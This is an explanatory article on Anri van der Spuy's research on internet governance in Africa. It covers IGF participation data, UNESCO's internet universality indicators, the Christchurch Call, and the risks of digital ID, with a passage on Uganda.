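# Anri van der Spuy on internet governance, digital rights and AI policy in Africa

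## Who is Anri van der Spuy, and what has the work covered?

Anri van der Spuy is a South African lawyer and researcher who works on digital policy in Africa. Much of this work concerns internet governance, the making of shared rules, norms and procedures that shape the internet's development and use. Most of the rest covers digital inequality, digital ID (electronic systems for recording and checking people's identity), and the risks to people when governments and donors promote digital technology as a means of development. Van der Spuy is a senior associate of Research ICT Africa (RIA), a digital policy think tank in Cape Town, and advises a programme on African Union data policy.

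AI is a small and fairly recent part of this work. The newest public profile, *Anri van der Spuy*, is from the London School of Economics (LSE), where Van der Spuy is a visiting fellow. It lists "AI risk in development" among seven areas of expertise, but none of the five publications LSE selected for it has AI in the title. An older LSE page from the doctoral years, *Anri Van der Spuy*, doesn't list AI as an area of expertise, and none of the 34 publications it lists up to 2020 has AI in the title. The closest is a 2016 blog post about who would be invited to the "fourth industrial revolution". Titles are a crude measure, since a report on data governance may well discuss AI, but the lists leave little doubt that AI is a small part of the work.

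### Career

Van der Spuy earned degrees in law and journalism and a master's in media, democracy and development at Stellenbosch University, near Cape Town. Van der Spuy then worked as an attorney, according to a profile on the website GenderIT, *Anri van der Spuy*, and later earned a master's in media and communications governance at LSE on a Chevening scholarship from the British government.

In late 2013 and early 2014, Van der Spuy's posts for an LSE media policy blog covered contempt of court online, the Leveson inquiry into the British press, and open justice in the case of the athlete Oscar Pistorius. By June 2014 Van der Spuy had turned to internet governance, writing about a meeting of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names. In 2015 Van der Spuy edited a series for the same blog on the United Nations' ten-year review of its internet summit.

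Van der Spuy then spent several years consulting for UNESCO (the UN's education, science and culture agency), the Internet Society, ICANN and others. At Research ICT Africa (RIA), Van der Spuy managed the Africa Digital Policy Project as a senior researcher. RIA set up the project after Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) called for regional "cyberpolicy" think tanks in the Global South. According to RIA's *Africa Digital Policy*, the project studied policy for an internet that respects human rights, is secure and leaves room for innovation. Through the same call, the IDRC also funded a centre in Bangalore and a Latin American network, and RIA collaborated with both. For the project, Van der Spuy and three colleagues wrote an October 2018 policy brief on collaboration in cybersecurity in Mauritius.

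Van der Spuy's writing from these years includes joint work on the treatment of gig workers and on South Africa's use of mobile phone data to trace coronavirus contacts. In May 2019 Van der Spuy published an op-ed on the Christchurch Call, a pledge by governments and technology companies to remove terrorist content from the internet, and warned in its title that African governments could use the Call against legitimate dissent. The older LSE page also lists Van der Spuy as a member of an advisory board to the Christchurch Call process.

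Van der Spuy stopped managing the project before starting a doctorate at LSE under Robin Mansell and Ellen Helsper. The 2023 thesis, *Unveiling digital development risks*, is about the uncertain outcomes of using digital technology for development.

Some profiles still online give out-of-date roles. A Research ICT Africa (RIA) page still lists Van der Spuy as manager of the policy project. *Anri van der Spuy* (2025), a profile from REPHRAIN, a British research centre on online harms, still describes Van der Spuy as a doctoral student two years after the thesis. Van der Spuy's work also includes the REPHRAIN project, which is on the sexual exploitation of children online. The newest LSE profile is undated, but it lists a 2024 report and a forthcoming paper, so it almost certainly dates from 2024 or later. It describes Van der Spuy as a visiting fellow at LSE's Firoz Lalji Institute for Africa,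 a senior associate of RIA, and an independent consultant whose clients include DataCipation, a joint programme of the African Union Commission and the German government.

### RIA and research on commission

Research ICT Africa (RIA) is a not-for-profit organisation that has studied digital policy and regulation for about two decades. It collects data, runs surveys, trains regulators and advises governments, with research partners in more than 20 African countries. RIA's *Focus and programmes* now lists "AI and advanced tech policy" as one of six programmes.

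Donors and clients fund Research ICT Africa (RIA). The donors it names include the IDRC, the Swedish development agency SIDA and the Open Society Foundation. Its clients include the World Bank, the African Development Bank, several UN agencies, and the governments of Mauritius, Namibia and South Africa. The Gates Foundation's *Research ICT Africa* (2021) records a commitment of $2,999,490 over 62 months for surveys and research on digital inclusion, with a major focus on gender. RIA therefore advises some of the governments whose policies it studies, and foreign funders help decide which African questions it studies. These ties do not discredit its findings, but they help explain why some subjects, such as gender gaps in access, come up so often.

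Much of Van der Spuy's own work is also commissioned research, in which an agency chooses a subject, hires an outside researcher or a consortium, and publishes the result under its own name. UNESCO commissioned *What if we all governed the Internet?* (2017), a study of who takes part in internet governance, in this way. UNESCO's record of the launch, *Towards Meaningful Multistakeholder Mechanisms in Internet Governance* (2017), calls Van der Spuy an "independent expert commissioned for the research". According to that record, UNESCO wanted the study to help carry out a framework that favoured an internet governed by many groups together. Van der Spuy was free to ask how well such participation worked, but UNESCO had adopted it as a principle before the research began.

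A commissioned text may present its author's views or the agency's, depending on how the agency adopts it. The 2017 study has one named author, Van der Spuy, who can fairly be credited with its analysis. A note under Van der Spuy's summary of the study on an LSE blog that November said that the post was written in a personal capacity and did not reflect UNESCO's views. UNESCO's later indicators for assessing a country's internet are the agency's own instrument, although two researchers are named on the report. David Souter, a British consultant and frequent co-author, led the research, and Van der Spuy worked on it as a colleague. Souter explained in a post for the Association for Progressive Communications (APC) that the indicators drew on 18 months of research and consultation before the council of a UNESCO programme approved them. Partners in such a project can still voice their own doubts.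 In Research ICT Africa's *UNESCO publishes internet universality framework* (2019), RIA welcomed the indicators it had helped to test, but added that African states lacked the necessary data and the capacity to collect it.

### The 2017 report on the digital gender divide

Authorship is less clear in the work closest to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for telecommunications. The ITU houses the secretariat of the Broadband Commission for Sustainable Development, a UN body that brings together company heads, officials and heads of agencies. In March 2016 the commission formed a working group on the gap between men's and women's use of the internet, and a year later the group published the commission's *Recommendations for action* (2017).

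Van der Spuy's older LSE page lists this report as the work of Souter and van der Spuy. The report itself thanks them for "additional contributions and support" and credits GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, with coordinating the drafting. The report calls for "effective, tangible and measurable action" on the gender gap, and the same phrase appears in *Women's Digital Inclusion*, a 2018 background paper for the G20 by van der Spuy and Souter. The two may therefore have shaped the report's wording, though its recommendations are the working group's.

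The report opens with ITU estimates of the gender gap in internet use. The ITU defines this gap as the share of men online minus the share of women online, divided by the share of men online. If 50% of men and 44% of women are online, the gap is 12%. The global gap grew from 11% in 2013 to 12% in 2016. It was 23% in Africa and 31% in the least developed countries, the UN's category for the poorest and most vulnerable states.

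These figures are hard to reconcile with the working group's own complaint that no globally representative data on internet access existed for men and women separately. A rise of one percentage point between two estimates is weak evidence of a trend, but the African gap is wide enough that it would remain even if the estimates were off by a good deal.

Better data was therefore the first of the group's four areas for action. It asked governments to collect official statistics by sex, and companies to do the same for their customer data and consider sharing the results. Second, it asked for gender targets in broadband plans and budgets, with someone accountable for meeting them. It found that broadband plans often left out women and that gender equality plans often left out the internet.

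The third and longest area covers the barriers themselves, starting with cost. Women often have lower incomes and less control over money, and a woman who borrows a phone cannot privately look up information on subjects such as sexual health. The group proposed cheaper devices and data, shared infrastructure, safe places for public access, and public funds to extend networks into neglected areas. For harassment and surveillance, both online and offline, it recommended research, awareness campaigns, protection measures and better reporting procedures. It added that safety fears should not become an excuse for keeping women offline. The remaining barriers were a lack of digital skills and confidence and a shortage of content that women found relevant. The fourth area was cooperation, mainly through sharing tools and case studies.

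GSMA's director general chaired the group, UNESCO's head co-chaired it, and Facebook, Microsoft, Nokia and Ericsson had seats alongside UN Women and civil society experts such as APC. GSMA had estimated that closing the gap in mobile phone ownership and use would be worth $170 billion to the industry between 2015 and 2020. Affordable radio spectrum and public subsidy for rural networks would suit GSMA's members, and could well help rural women too. Women's place in the technology industry, including in senior posts, was outside the group's main focus.

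The report was non-binding, and members made voluntary commitments instead. GSMA, for example, would train officials, and the operator VimpelCom would aim new financial services in Algeria, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan partly at women. The Broadband Commission's September update, *Bridging the Gender Gap in Internet and Broadband Access and Use* (2017), described progress on many of these commitments and listed some new ones.

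### Internet governance and the Internet Governance Forum

In internet governance, it is typical for company heads and ministers to write recommendations together in a UN body that has no power to enforce them. No single organisation runs the internet. Private companies own most of the networks and services. Engineers in the Internet Engineering Task Force write technical standards, ICANN coordinates names and addresses, and governments make law within their borders.

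Governments agreed on a working definition of internet governance at the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN summit that met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. The summit's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005) defines it as governments, the private sector and civil society developing and applying shared principles, norms, rules, decision-making procedures and programmes that shape how the internet evolves and is used. The governments stated that internet governance includes security, affordability and development as well as internet names and addresses.

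They also added a qualification: each group acts "in their respective roles". Under the Agenda, authority over public policy is "the sovereign right of States", companies have an important role in the technical and economic fields, and civil society has one "especially at community level". It calls for internet management to be "multilateral", the usual word for dealings among governments, but also recommends a "multi-stakeholder approach" as far as possible. Governments that want control and activists who want a role in decisions can therefore both find support in the text.

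Multistakeholder participation is the activist's side of that ambiguity. In the 2017 blog post, Van der Spuy defined it broadly as the participation of all relevant stakeholders in developing rules and norms that may affect the internet, and did not mention separate roles. The Internet Society (2025), a long-standing advocate of the model, argues that it suits the internet because decisions affect people in many countries, require several kinds of expertise, and work only if those affected accept them as legitimate. That argument is strongest if the people affected can take part, but travel, staff time and specialist knowledge cost money, and poorer countries have less to spend.

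The negotiators in Tunis urged international organisations to ensure that all stakeholders, particularly from developing countries, could take part in policy decisions. They also underlined the need to "maximize the participation of developing countries in decisions regarding Internet governance", and said that those decisions should reflect the countries' interests. The commitment is broad and soft, because the Agenda sets no target for participation and makes international help with building the necessary skills voluntary.

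The same document created the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly UN meeting open to governments, companies, civil society and technical experts. The first meeting took place in Athens in 2006. The forum's mandate is to discuss policy, exchange good practice, identify emerging issues and, "where appropriate", make recommendations. Two of its twelve tasks are to strengthen developing countries' engagement in internet governance and to help them build the capacity for it. Another is to assess whether internet governance lives up to the summit's principles. But the IGF has no oversight function or role in technical operations, and its process is non-binding.

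The IGF's lack of binding power is a weakness, but companies and governments may speak more freely because of it, and small organisations can question them in the same room. A country can also participate fully in the IGF without helping to make any decisions, because the forum makes none. Attendance is therefore at best a partial measure of progress on the Tunis promise, which was about decisions.

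The forum began on a temporary mandate, which the UN renewed in 2010 and 2015. On 17 December 2025 the General Assembly made it permanent. In *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF*, Israel Rosas of the Internet Society (2025) called this a "significant victory" and reported that governments had also reaffirmed the multistakeholder approach. The next meeting, the 21st, will take place online and in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December 2026, under the theme "Governing the Internet in the Age of Intelligence" (APC, 2026).

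## Who takes part in governing the internet, and who is left out?

Multistakeholder participation took shape when the internet was much smaller. In a 2017 study for UNESCO, Van der Spuy asked whether it still works now that whole economies depend on the internet and both governments and companies want more say over it. The study reviews the literature since the UN's first internet summit in 2003 and examines four cases.

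In the blog summary, Van der Spuy asks whether participation is "a mere fig leaf that allows corporates to avoid accountability". A company can sit on panels with activists, cite the panels as proof that it listens, and still make its important decisions in private. But participation might also protect the internet from capture by governments. Van der Spuy doesn't settle the question but faults companies for staying away from open forums or taking part less transparently, which strains the forums' legitimacy.

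Two of the cases had legal effects that advanced rights, according to the foreword to UNESCO's *What if We All Governed the Internet?* (2017). These are presumably Brazil and South Korea. In Brazil, many groups took part in the process that led to the Marco Civil da Internet, a law on rights online. In South Korea, several groups worked together on a constitutional challenge to a law that required internet users to verify their real names.

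The other two cases helped "wider norms and processes". The Kenya ICT Action Network (KICTANet) made multistakeholder consultation an established part of the country's technology policy. The IGF's best practice forum on gender, a working group active between the yearly meetings, promoted the norm that women should have safe and meaningful internet access. At the study's launch, Jac SM Kee of APC said this approach had "helped recognize online gender-based violence".

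All four are success stories, and UNESCO's record of the launch calls them "good practices". They show that participation can go together with good results, but not how often it fails or whether Brazil would have passed a similar law without it. The Korean case is also an odd fit, because groups that challenge a law together in court aren't writing rules with the government. At the launch, Grace Githaiga of KICTANet cautioned that each experience depends on its context and that people should keep their expectations realistic.

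Van der Spuy used the cases to draw up a set of values for effective participation, along with recommendations and proposed indicators. The indicators were meant for a larger UNESCO project that had already begun.

### The ROAM principles and UNESCO's indicators

In 2015 UNESCO's member states endorsed four principles, which say that the internet should respect human rights, be open, be accessible to all, and develop through multistakeholder participation. UNESCO calls these the ROAM principles, after their initials. They are too general to check a country against, so UNESCO hired a consortium that included APC and Research ICT Africa (RIA) to turn them into indicators.

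The final 2019 framework has 303 indicators, 109 of which form a shorter core set. Research ICT Africa, which names Van der Spuy as a co-author with Souter, counts 124 questions under 25 themes. Besides the four ROAM categories, the framework has one for issues that cut across them, such as gender, children and security, and another for background facts about the country's economy and population.

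Assessment is voluntary. In the draft that went to its programme council, UNESCO (2018) recommended a small research team with varied experience. The team answers each question with one or more of three kinds of evidence: statistics, facts about laws and institutions, and qualitative material such as interviews and reports. It then identifies where policy falls short. According to the IGF (2024), every country that has carried out an assessment has set up an advisory board of different groups to steer it.

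The framework produces no score, and UNESCO doesn't rank countries. This makes it safer for governments with poor results to take part, but also puts less pressure on them to act on those results.

One of the core indicators in the 2018 draft is meant to show whether a country's government and other groups "actively participate" in major international forums. It is the number of people from the country who take part in global and regional IGFs, per million inhabitants, broken down by stakeholder group and sex. This favours small countries. A country of 20 million people that sends ten participants would score 0.5 per million, while an island state of 500,000 that sends two would score 4 per million, eight times as much with fewer participants. The indicator also doesn't measure how active the participants are.

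More than 40 countries had used the framework by December 2024, when UNESCO launched a shorter version. Souter, who also led the revision, said at IGF's *High-Level Launch Advancing Internet Universality 2.0* (2024) that researchers had used very few of the 200 or so optional indicators because of the work involved. The new version has 49 core questions and 88 core indicators, according to *Launch of revised framework* (2024), and gives more space to environmental harm and AI. Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #191 High-Level Launch* reports that the total number of indicators fell from 303 to 125.

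Tawfik Jelassi of UNESCO said at the launch that Senegal's assessment had helped the country carry out its 2025 digital strategy, though this is UNESCO's account of its own tool. The shorter list should make assessments cheaper, but it won't by itself supply the statistics that RIA found missing in African countries in 2019.

### Who attends the Internet Governance Forum

The IGF's own records have gaps too. Anriette Esterhuysen, who chaired the forum's advisory group in 2020 and 2021, noticed that people kept calling for a more inclusive IGF without citing specific evidence about who took part. RIA agreed to investigate, with funding from IGF supporters. The resulting study, *Beyond Multistakeholder Tokenism* (van der Spuy and Agüera Reneses, 2021), analysed registration data from 2006 to 2019 and the archives of four mailing lists.

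The researchers were insiders. Van der Spuy had worked as a consultant for the IGF, according to Daily Maverick's author profile, and Esterhuysen had coordinated the UNESCO indicators project. Their findings are still unflattering to the forum.

Attendance at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) grew from just over 1,600 in 2006 to almost 3,700 in 2019, and women's share rose from 30% to 42%. Civil society was the largest group in most years. The host country made little difference to total attendance but changed the regional mix. More Africans came when the IGF met in Nairobi or Sharm El-Sheikh, and more Latin Americans came when it met in Brazil or Mexico.

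The share of participants from the least developed countries (LDCs) stayed at about 5% a year from 2015 onwards, well below their share of the world's population. It had been higher before, at 8% (179 people) in 2009 and a peak of 13% in 2014. But the 13% represents only 83 people, which implies a total of about 640. Van der Spuy and Agüera Reneses warn that this total looks far too low compared with the IGF's annual report, so the 13% is probably an error in the data.

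The LDC figure describes the poorest states, not Africa as a whole. Many LDCs are African, but Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt are not LDCs, and several LDCs are in Asia. The study found no improvement in their position after 2015, and relatively few of the newcomers came from LDCs.

### The mailing lists

Much of the IGF's work takes place between its yearly meetings, in groups that write reports and collect good practices. For this part of the analysis, Agüera Reneses used the groups' public mailing lists as a rough guide to who contributes. The analysis used archives covering about three years for three of the lists, and the full archive of the fourth, which was about connecting the next billion users and closed in 2018.

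| Mailing list | Subscribers | Messages | Subscribers inactive over the last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination of the IGF's "dynamic coalitions" | 194 | 705 | 78% |
| Connecting the next billion | 348 | 809 | 96% |
| Gender and access | 279 | 422 | 94% |
| Cybersecurity | 378 | 360 | 94% |

IGF staff sent 46.55% of all the messages. The study's summary is wrong to describe "the majority of participants" as IGF staff, since this figure is below half and is a share of messages, not people. People outside the staff sent 63% of the messages on the cybersecurity list and 45% on the coordination list, which is the only list where staff clearly sent most of the messages.

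A footnote in the second annex defines "staff" to include fellows, interns, consultants and contractors, and anyone who had held such a role in the past. Van der Spuy would have counted as staff under this definition. Van der Spuy and Agüera Reneses had no reliable staff lists with dates, so they could not separate current employees from volunteers who had once had a contract. The share of messages from people whom the IGF was paying at the time was therefore probably lower than 46.55%.

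The body of the study makes the narrower, better-supported claim that a small number of people, mostly staff, account for most of the activity. Only 16 people sent more than 20 messages in any one year, and 11 of them were staff. But sending out meeting details and updates is often part of the staff's job, and nobody analysed what the messages said. A list with one organiser and many silent readers may still be useful to those readers, but it is a poor sign for a process that is supposed to draw its content from a wide range of people.

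### From attendance to influence

The 5% figure is not enough to conclude that LDCs have little influence over the internet. That conclusion also assumes that the people who register turn up, that those who turn up speak, that others listen, and that the discussion affects decisions elsewhere, none of which the registration data can confirm. Van der Spuy and Agüera Reneses point out that some people come to the IGF to lobby or hold private meetings and may never attend a session.

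The last assumption is the most doubtful, since the IGF makes no binding decisions. LDC governments have other channels, including an equal vote in the UN General Assembly. Engineers, small companies and activists in these countries have nothing comparable, so a place at the IGF may matter more to them.

Low attendance is still evidence of limited influence. People who don't attend, in person or online, can't raise problems that others have missed, and officials who meet few people from LDCs will find it easier to overlook them. But a doubling of the LDC share would, on its own, be little evidence that anyone had gained influence.

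Tjahja, Shahin and Meyer (2022), in *Who Do You Think We Are?*, reached a similar view of the data with a different method. They tracked individuals through the IGF's public attendance lists for the same years and found 18,968 different people, about 10,000 of whom had come only once. Around 60% of attendees at each meeting were new. An open forum should attract newcomers, but someone who comes once has little chance to build the personal connections that, according to Tjahja and colleagues, help shape outcomes at the IGF.

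They also found that the stakeholder categories are unreliable. People choose their own category when they register, and staff of the same organisation often choose different ones. Employees of GIZ, the German development agency, registered under five categories, from government to civil society. Some police and military bodies registered as civil society, as did students who had come to learn. The lists also include translators and captioners. This weakens the RIA finding that civil society is the largest group, because the category includes many people who don't represent civil society.

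The two analyses overlap too much for one to independently confirm the other. Both depend on the IGF's registration forms, and Tjahja and colleagues could use only the names of people who had agreed to be listed publicly. They had no data on where individuals lived, so they could not check the LDC figure. They also said they had not studied what people do at the meetings.

Van der Spuy and Agüera Reneses called their findings provisional. They had also planned to study barriers to participation, but dropped most of that work for lack of data. They could not get access to the UN security department's records of who physically registered at each meeting. The forms they could use changed over the years. Some years had no information on age or least developed country (LDC) status, and the forms were inconsistent about whether a participant's country meant country of birth or of residence. None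 of the data covered disability, language or differences of opinion within a group.

Most of their recommendations are therefore about the IGF's records. They asked the IGF to reconcile its data sets after every meeting, keep its questions the same from year to year, and give researchers access to anonymised data. They also proposed a working group on participation. These changes would not bring anyone from an LDC to a meeting, but without them the IGF can't tell whether its efforts to do so are working.

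The forum's more recent figures have some of the same problems. IGF (2025) reports that over 70% of participants at the 2025 meeting in Norway came from developed countries. It puts Africa's share at 10% in the text and 14% in a chart of all participants. Two thirds of the 33 remote hubs, where people gather locally to join online, were in Africa. But the statistics group countries by level of human development and give no figure for LDCs, so they can't show whether the 5% has changed.

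### What governments decided in 2025

When governments made the IGF permanent in December 2025, they also called for measures to ensure "more effective participation" by people from developing countries, particularly African and least developed countries (UN General Assembly, *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly*, 2025). They asked the IGF to report every year to a UN commission on its progress in broadening participation. They also asked UN bodies to take the forum's outcomes into account in their work, which might make attendance somewhat more worthwhile.

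The UN General Assembly promised the forum's secretariat "appropriate staffing and resources" within the UN's budget procedures, and invited the Secretary-General to propose a way to fund the forum sustainably. The resolution's section on internet governance sets no target for participation from Africa or the least developed countries, and no travel budget. Governments also kept the Tunis definition of internet governance, including the phrase "in their respective roles".

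The yearly reports could be a chance to keep the better records called for in the 2021 study. The first report will be hard to interpret because the forum's next meeting is in Nairobi and, if past meetings are a guide, holding it in Africa will raise the African share. It would be fairer to compare that share with the share at earlier African meetings, or at the next meeting held elsewhere.

### The Christchurch Call and its risks for Africa

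The IGF only discusses rules. Governments and companies sometimes agree on them in much smaller groups, and in May 2019 Van der Spuy wrote about one such agreement, the Christchurch Call, a voluntary pledge against terrorist and violent extremist content online. New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched it two months after a white supremacist murdered 51 people in Christchurch, New Zealand, on 15 March 2019 and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video within a day.

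When Van der Spuy's article *The Christchurch Call could potentially be used to clamp down on legitimate* appeared in Daily Maverick in 2019, eighteen governments and eight large companies had signed the Call. Senegal was the only African signatory. Van der Spuy accepted that platforms cause harm and that self-regulation wasn't working well. The article also argues that African policymakers pay too little attention to online risks, and that new users with weaker literacy skills are especially exposed to them.

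Van der Spuy wrote that African governments had too often used online harms to justify internet shutdowns or taxes on going online. After the Easter bombings in Sri Lanka that April, the country's government had blocked some social media, supposedly to stop disinformation. A pledge that gives no new legal powers could still help such a government present censorship at home as part of a respectable international effort.

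The headline makes a stronger claim than the article does. Research ICT Africa's *How should we let the Christchurch call ricochet in Africa?* (2019) is the same piece under a milder title. Neither version gives an example of a government using the Call against its critics, and there could hardly have been one within a week of the launch. The Sri Lankan case came before the Call, and Van der Spuy names no African country where a shutdown took place. The argument is a plausible prediction from past behaviour, but a government willing to cut off the internet may not need the Call as an excuse.

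The Call's supporters could answer that the pledge was non-binding and that Ardern repeatedly described it as "a first step". She told civil society groups that "our response can't be to regulate immediately" and spent several hours listening to critics, who warned, among other things, that deleting footage can destroy evidence of war crimes. The Call later had an advisory network of civil society groups, as Lawfare reported two years after its launch, so critics could keep raising objections.

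The reply is reasonable about the Call's own intentions, but it doesn't fully address the concern. Ardern met the critics on 14 May, the day before the summit, which left little time for changes. Neither she nor the advisory network could control how a government that invoked the Call would behave at home. In 2025 the General Assembly stressed the importance of refraining from internet shutdowns, but it also relied on governments' restraint.

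More African signatures would not have solved the problem either. Van der Spuy feared that African governments would misuse the pledge, and a government can sign without consulting the journalists, opposition parties and ordinary users whom that misuse would harm. Whether people outside government can take part matters more to these groups than how many African states do.

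## Who bears the risk when digital technology is used for development?

Governments, donors and companies often introduce digital systems meant to benefit people who had no say in them. In the doctoral thesis *Unveiling digital development risks* (2023), Van der Spuy studied who deals with the consequences when the results are uncertain. Van der Spuy argues that digital technology has come to be widely treated as a cure-all for development problems, although its effects are largely speculative and nobody properly defines or manages its risks or benefits.

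Van der Spuy calls the problem "digital development risk". The thesis defines it as the risk that using digital technology for development will contribute to or worsen "uncertain outcome(s) with respect to responsible well-being". The standard is therefore how people's lives go, so a project could meet its own targets, such as the number of ID cards issued, and still turn out badly. The definition is a little circular because it uses the word "risk", but a framework that Van der Spuy co-wrote in 2024 defines risk itself.

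The thesis covers two cases: digital IDs in Africa, and South Africa's Covid-19 contact-tracing apps. Van der Spuy interviewed experts in depth, collected documents and looked for common themes. The main theme was that the organisations involved tended to avoid defining or managing the risks.

### How beneficiaries become "risk beneficiaries"

A digital ID system may involve a ministry, a foreign donor, a development bank and a technology supplier. If none of them sets out what could go wrong and who would deal with it, each can later say that it was someone else's job. The German sociologist Ulrich Beck used the term "organised irresponsibility" for situations like this, where many actors help to create a risk and none answers for it. This can happen without bad faith, even when each of them does its own part well.

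When there is no agreement on who is responsible for a risk, powerful actors can ignore it, play it down or shift it to someone else. Van der Spuy connects this with "risk arbitrage". In finance, arbitrage means profiting from a difference in price between two markets. In development, the comparable difference is in how well people are protected. Where regulation is weak, an agency or vendor can keep the gains from a project and leave the risks with people who cannot refuse them.

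Those people then have to manage the risks themselves, so the intended beneficiaries of development become what Van der Spuy calls "risk beneficiaries". This can create or deepen socio-digital inequality (unequal access to digital technology and unequal results from it), because someone with money and time can travel to an office to correct a record more easily than someone without.

*Towards the Evaluation of Socio-Digital ID Ecosystems in Africa* (van der Spuy, Bhandari and colleagues, 2021) cites newspaper reports from September 2018 that Lesotho's national ID office had suspended its services. The company that ran the digital platform had stopped work because the government hadn't paid it. Services stopped again in 2019 over unpaid fees. The company could limit its losses by stopping work, but people who needed a new card at the time could do little except wait, because the law required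 banks, insurers and mobile operators to accept only the national ID card.

The thesis has stronger evidence about institutions than about the people affected. Experts can explain how a ministry and a vendor divided their responsibilities, but are less able to describe how a pensioner or a refugee copes. An agency may also fail to manage risk because it lacks staff or money, not because it avoids scrutiny. The result may be the same for the pensioner, but an agency without staff needs funding, while one that avoids scrutiny needs a stronger regulator.

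Contact tracing is a useful second case because an emergency leaves little time to define risks. Contact-tracing apps use phones to warn people who may have been near someone infected. Platzky Miller, Sander and Srinivasan (2022), in *Control, Extract, Legitimate*, found that digital responses to Covid-19 across Africa, including tracing apps and vaccine passports, largely failed in their public health aims but created new possibilities for governing people. This finding covers the whole continent, so it doesn't establish how well South Africa's apps worked. If they also failed to protect public health, their users accepted a risk to their data for little protection in return.

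### Digital ID in ten African countries

Much more published evidence supports the digital ID case, most of it from the 2021 study that includes the Lesotho episode. Research ICT Africa (RIA) ran the study with the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), an Indian non-profit, and the Omidyar Network funded it. Van der Spuy wrote the comparison with Vrinda Bhandari, Shruti Trikanad and Yesha Tshering Paul. It covers Ghana, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda and Zimbabwe.

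There are good reasons to want better ID systems. An estimated 500 million people in Africa have neither a birth certificate nor a national ID, and many of them can't vote, get healthcare or receive aid as a result. In sub-Saharan Africa, women are almost 10 percentage points less likely than men to have an ID. Van der Spuy and colleagues therefore asked whether digital ID gives people more choices or makes existing inequalities worse, rather than whether it is good or bad in itself.

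Local researchers wrote a case study of each country. They attended two training workshops, met the organisers every fortnight, and had each draft reviewed at least three times. They all used the same questions, which CIS had developed to assess Aadhaar, India's digital ID system. Some questions concern the rule of law, such as whether a clear law sets out who may use the data and gives people a way to complain. Others concern rights, specifically whether the loss of privacy is necessary and proportionate and whether the system shuts people out. The last set covers whether the government assessed the likely harms and took steps to reduce them.

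Most of the countries had a law on their ID system, but these laws often had large gaps. Rwanda's did not cover the digital uses of the ID, and Zimbabwe had no general law on digital ID. In Rwanda and Lesotho, the agency that ran the database also regulated it. In Tanzania, officials who mishandled data were protected from prosecution.

Private companies could access some of the data in almost every country. Tanzania's ID agency charged companies and public bodies 500 shillings (about $0.22) per query, and its revenue reportedly grew by 177%. A parliamentary report found that the agency had given at least 41 companies and 26 public institutions access to the database without the required paperwork. Governments also collected a lot of data. Ghana recorded more than 30 facts about each person, including height and eye colour, and Kenya's system called for earlobe geometry.

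All the researchers concluded that the loss of privacy was out of proportion to the benefits. The method may have encouraged this striking agreement across very different countries. The CIS questions start from the assumption that moving from paper to digital ID increases the risk to privacy, and RIA and CIS did not check the findings in the case studies. RIA also picked the countries partly for their interesting problems, so they are not a representative sample of the continent.

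In most of the ten countries studied, people needed a national ID for important services, even where no law strictly required it. In Zimbabwe, an estimated 300,000 people in the Matabeleland provinces had no documents because their parents died in massacres of opposition supporters after independence. Some clinics there withheld birth records until mothers paid their bills, and nobody can register for a national ID without a birth certificate. Lesotho did not give refugees a national ID or any alternative to it.

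Many of these problems began with paper-based ID systems. Grace Mutung'u, who wrote the Kenyan case study, described digital ID there as new wine in old skins, because the government had added technology without fixing the underlying colonial registration system. A digital system can still make an old exclusion worse. For example, a missing birth certificate matters more once a person needs an ID to get a phone number or open a bank account.

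Almost none of the ten countries in the study had a publicly available risk assessment. Nigeria had carried out a thorough one on privacy, but it left out exclusion. Lesotho reportedly did an assessment but never published it, and Kenya's government admitted in court that it had not done one. None of the countries' ID laws included a plan for system failure.

This is good evidence that governments often leave risks undefined. Lack of capacity could explain a missing assessment, but it is a poor explanation for one that a government completed but did not release. Van der Spuy worked on both the study and the thesis, so they are not independent. A separate ten-country report by other authors also called for strong laws before biometric ID is introduced and for citizens to help design it, according to Newsline's *Biometric ID systems blocking millions of citizens from fundamental rights and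 services*.

Some governments had taken steps to reduce exclusion. Tanzania accepted other biometric data when its system couldn't recognise a person's usual markers, and issued temporary certificates to people who had lost their cards. Ghana sent registration teams to communities and was reportedly opening offices in all 275 districts. Van der Spuy and colleagues recommended that every digital system have a non-digital alternative, that governments avoid making digital ID compulsory, and that they consult the people most likely to be left out. A paper alternative costs money to maintain, but it makes the state, rather than the individual, bear the consequences of a failed fingerprint scan.

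### Uganda

Uganda is the clearest example of how the burden can fall on individuals. Its government launched a national digital ID in 2014. Neema Iyer of the organisation Pollicy wrote the project's case study, *Digital Identity in Uganda* (2021). As van der Spuy and colleagues summarise it, registration is compulsory and people who don't register can face criminal penalties. Without an ID, a Ugandan can't use a bank, take out insurance or draw a pension, and women can't get reproductive healthcare.

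The law also allows government agencies to use the data for "related purposes". On that basis, the health ministry announced that only people with a national ID would get a Covid-19 vaccine, and the government backed down only after a public outcry. This is an example of mission creep, the study's term for the gradual spread of an ID system beyond its original purpose.

Ugandans who find an error in their own records must report it or risk a fine or prison. The law includes some measures to make the authorities check and correct the data, but a citizen can still be punished for failing to report an error that an official made. That citizen is a clear example of a "risk beneficiary".

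Fingerprint scanners also excluded some people. At a parliamentary hearing, a speaker described an old man whose thumb the machine couldn't read. Staff told him to go and find surgical alcohol to clean it. The human rights centre CHRGJ and Ugandan partners spent seven months investigating such exclusion for *Chased Away and Left to Die* (2021). CHRGJ reported that years of manual labour had worn away some people's fingerprints, and that at least 50,000 of the 200,000 eligible Ugandans over 80 could not get benefits such as the Senior Citizens' Grant, a cash payment. The scanners therefore work least well for old manual workers, who are among those most likely to need the grant.

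In *Are digital IDs in Uganda a tool for inclusion or exclusion?*, Iyer and Bonnita Nyamwire acknowledged that digital IDs could make services more efficient, convenient and transparent. More than 80% of women and 82% of men now hold a national ID, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Digital ID governance*. That leaves nearly one person in five without one, and they become worse off as more services require an ID.

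### Counting good outcomes as risks

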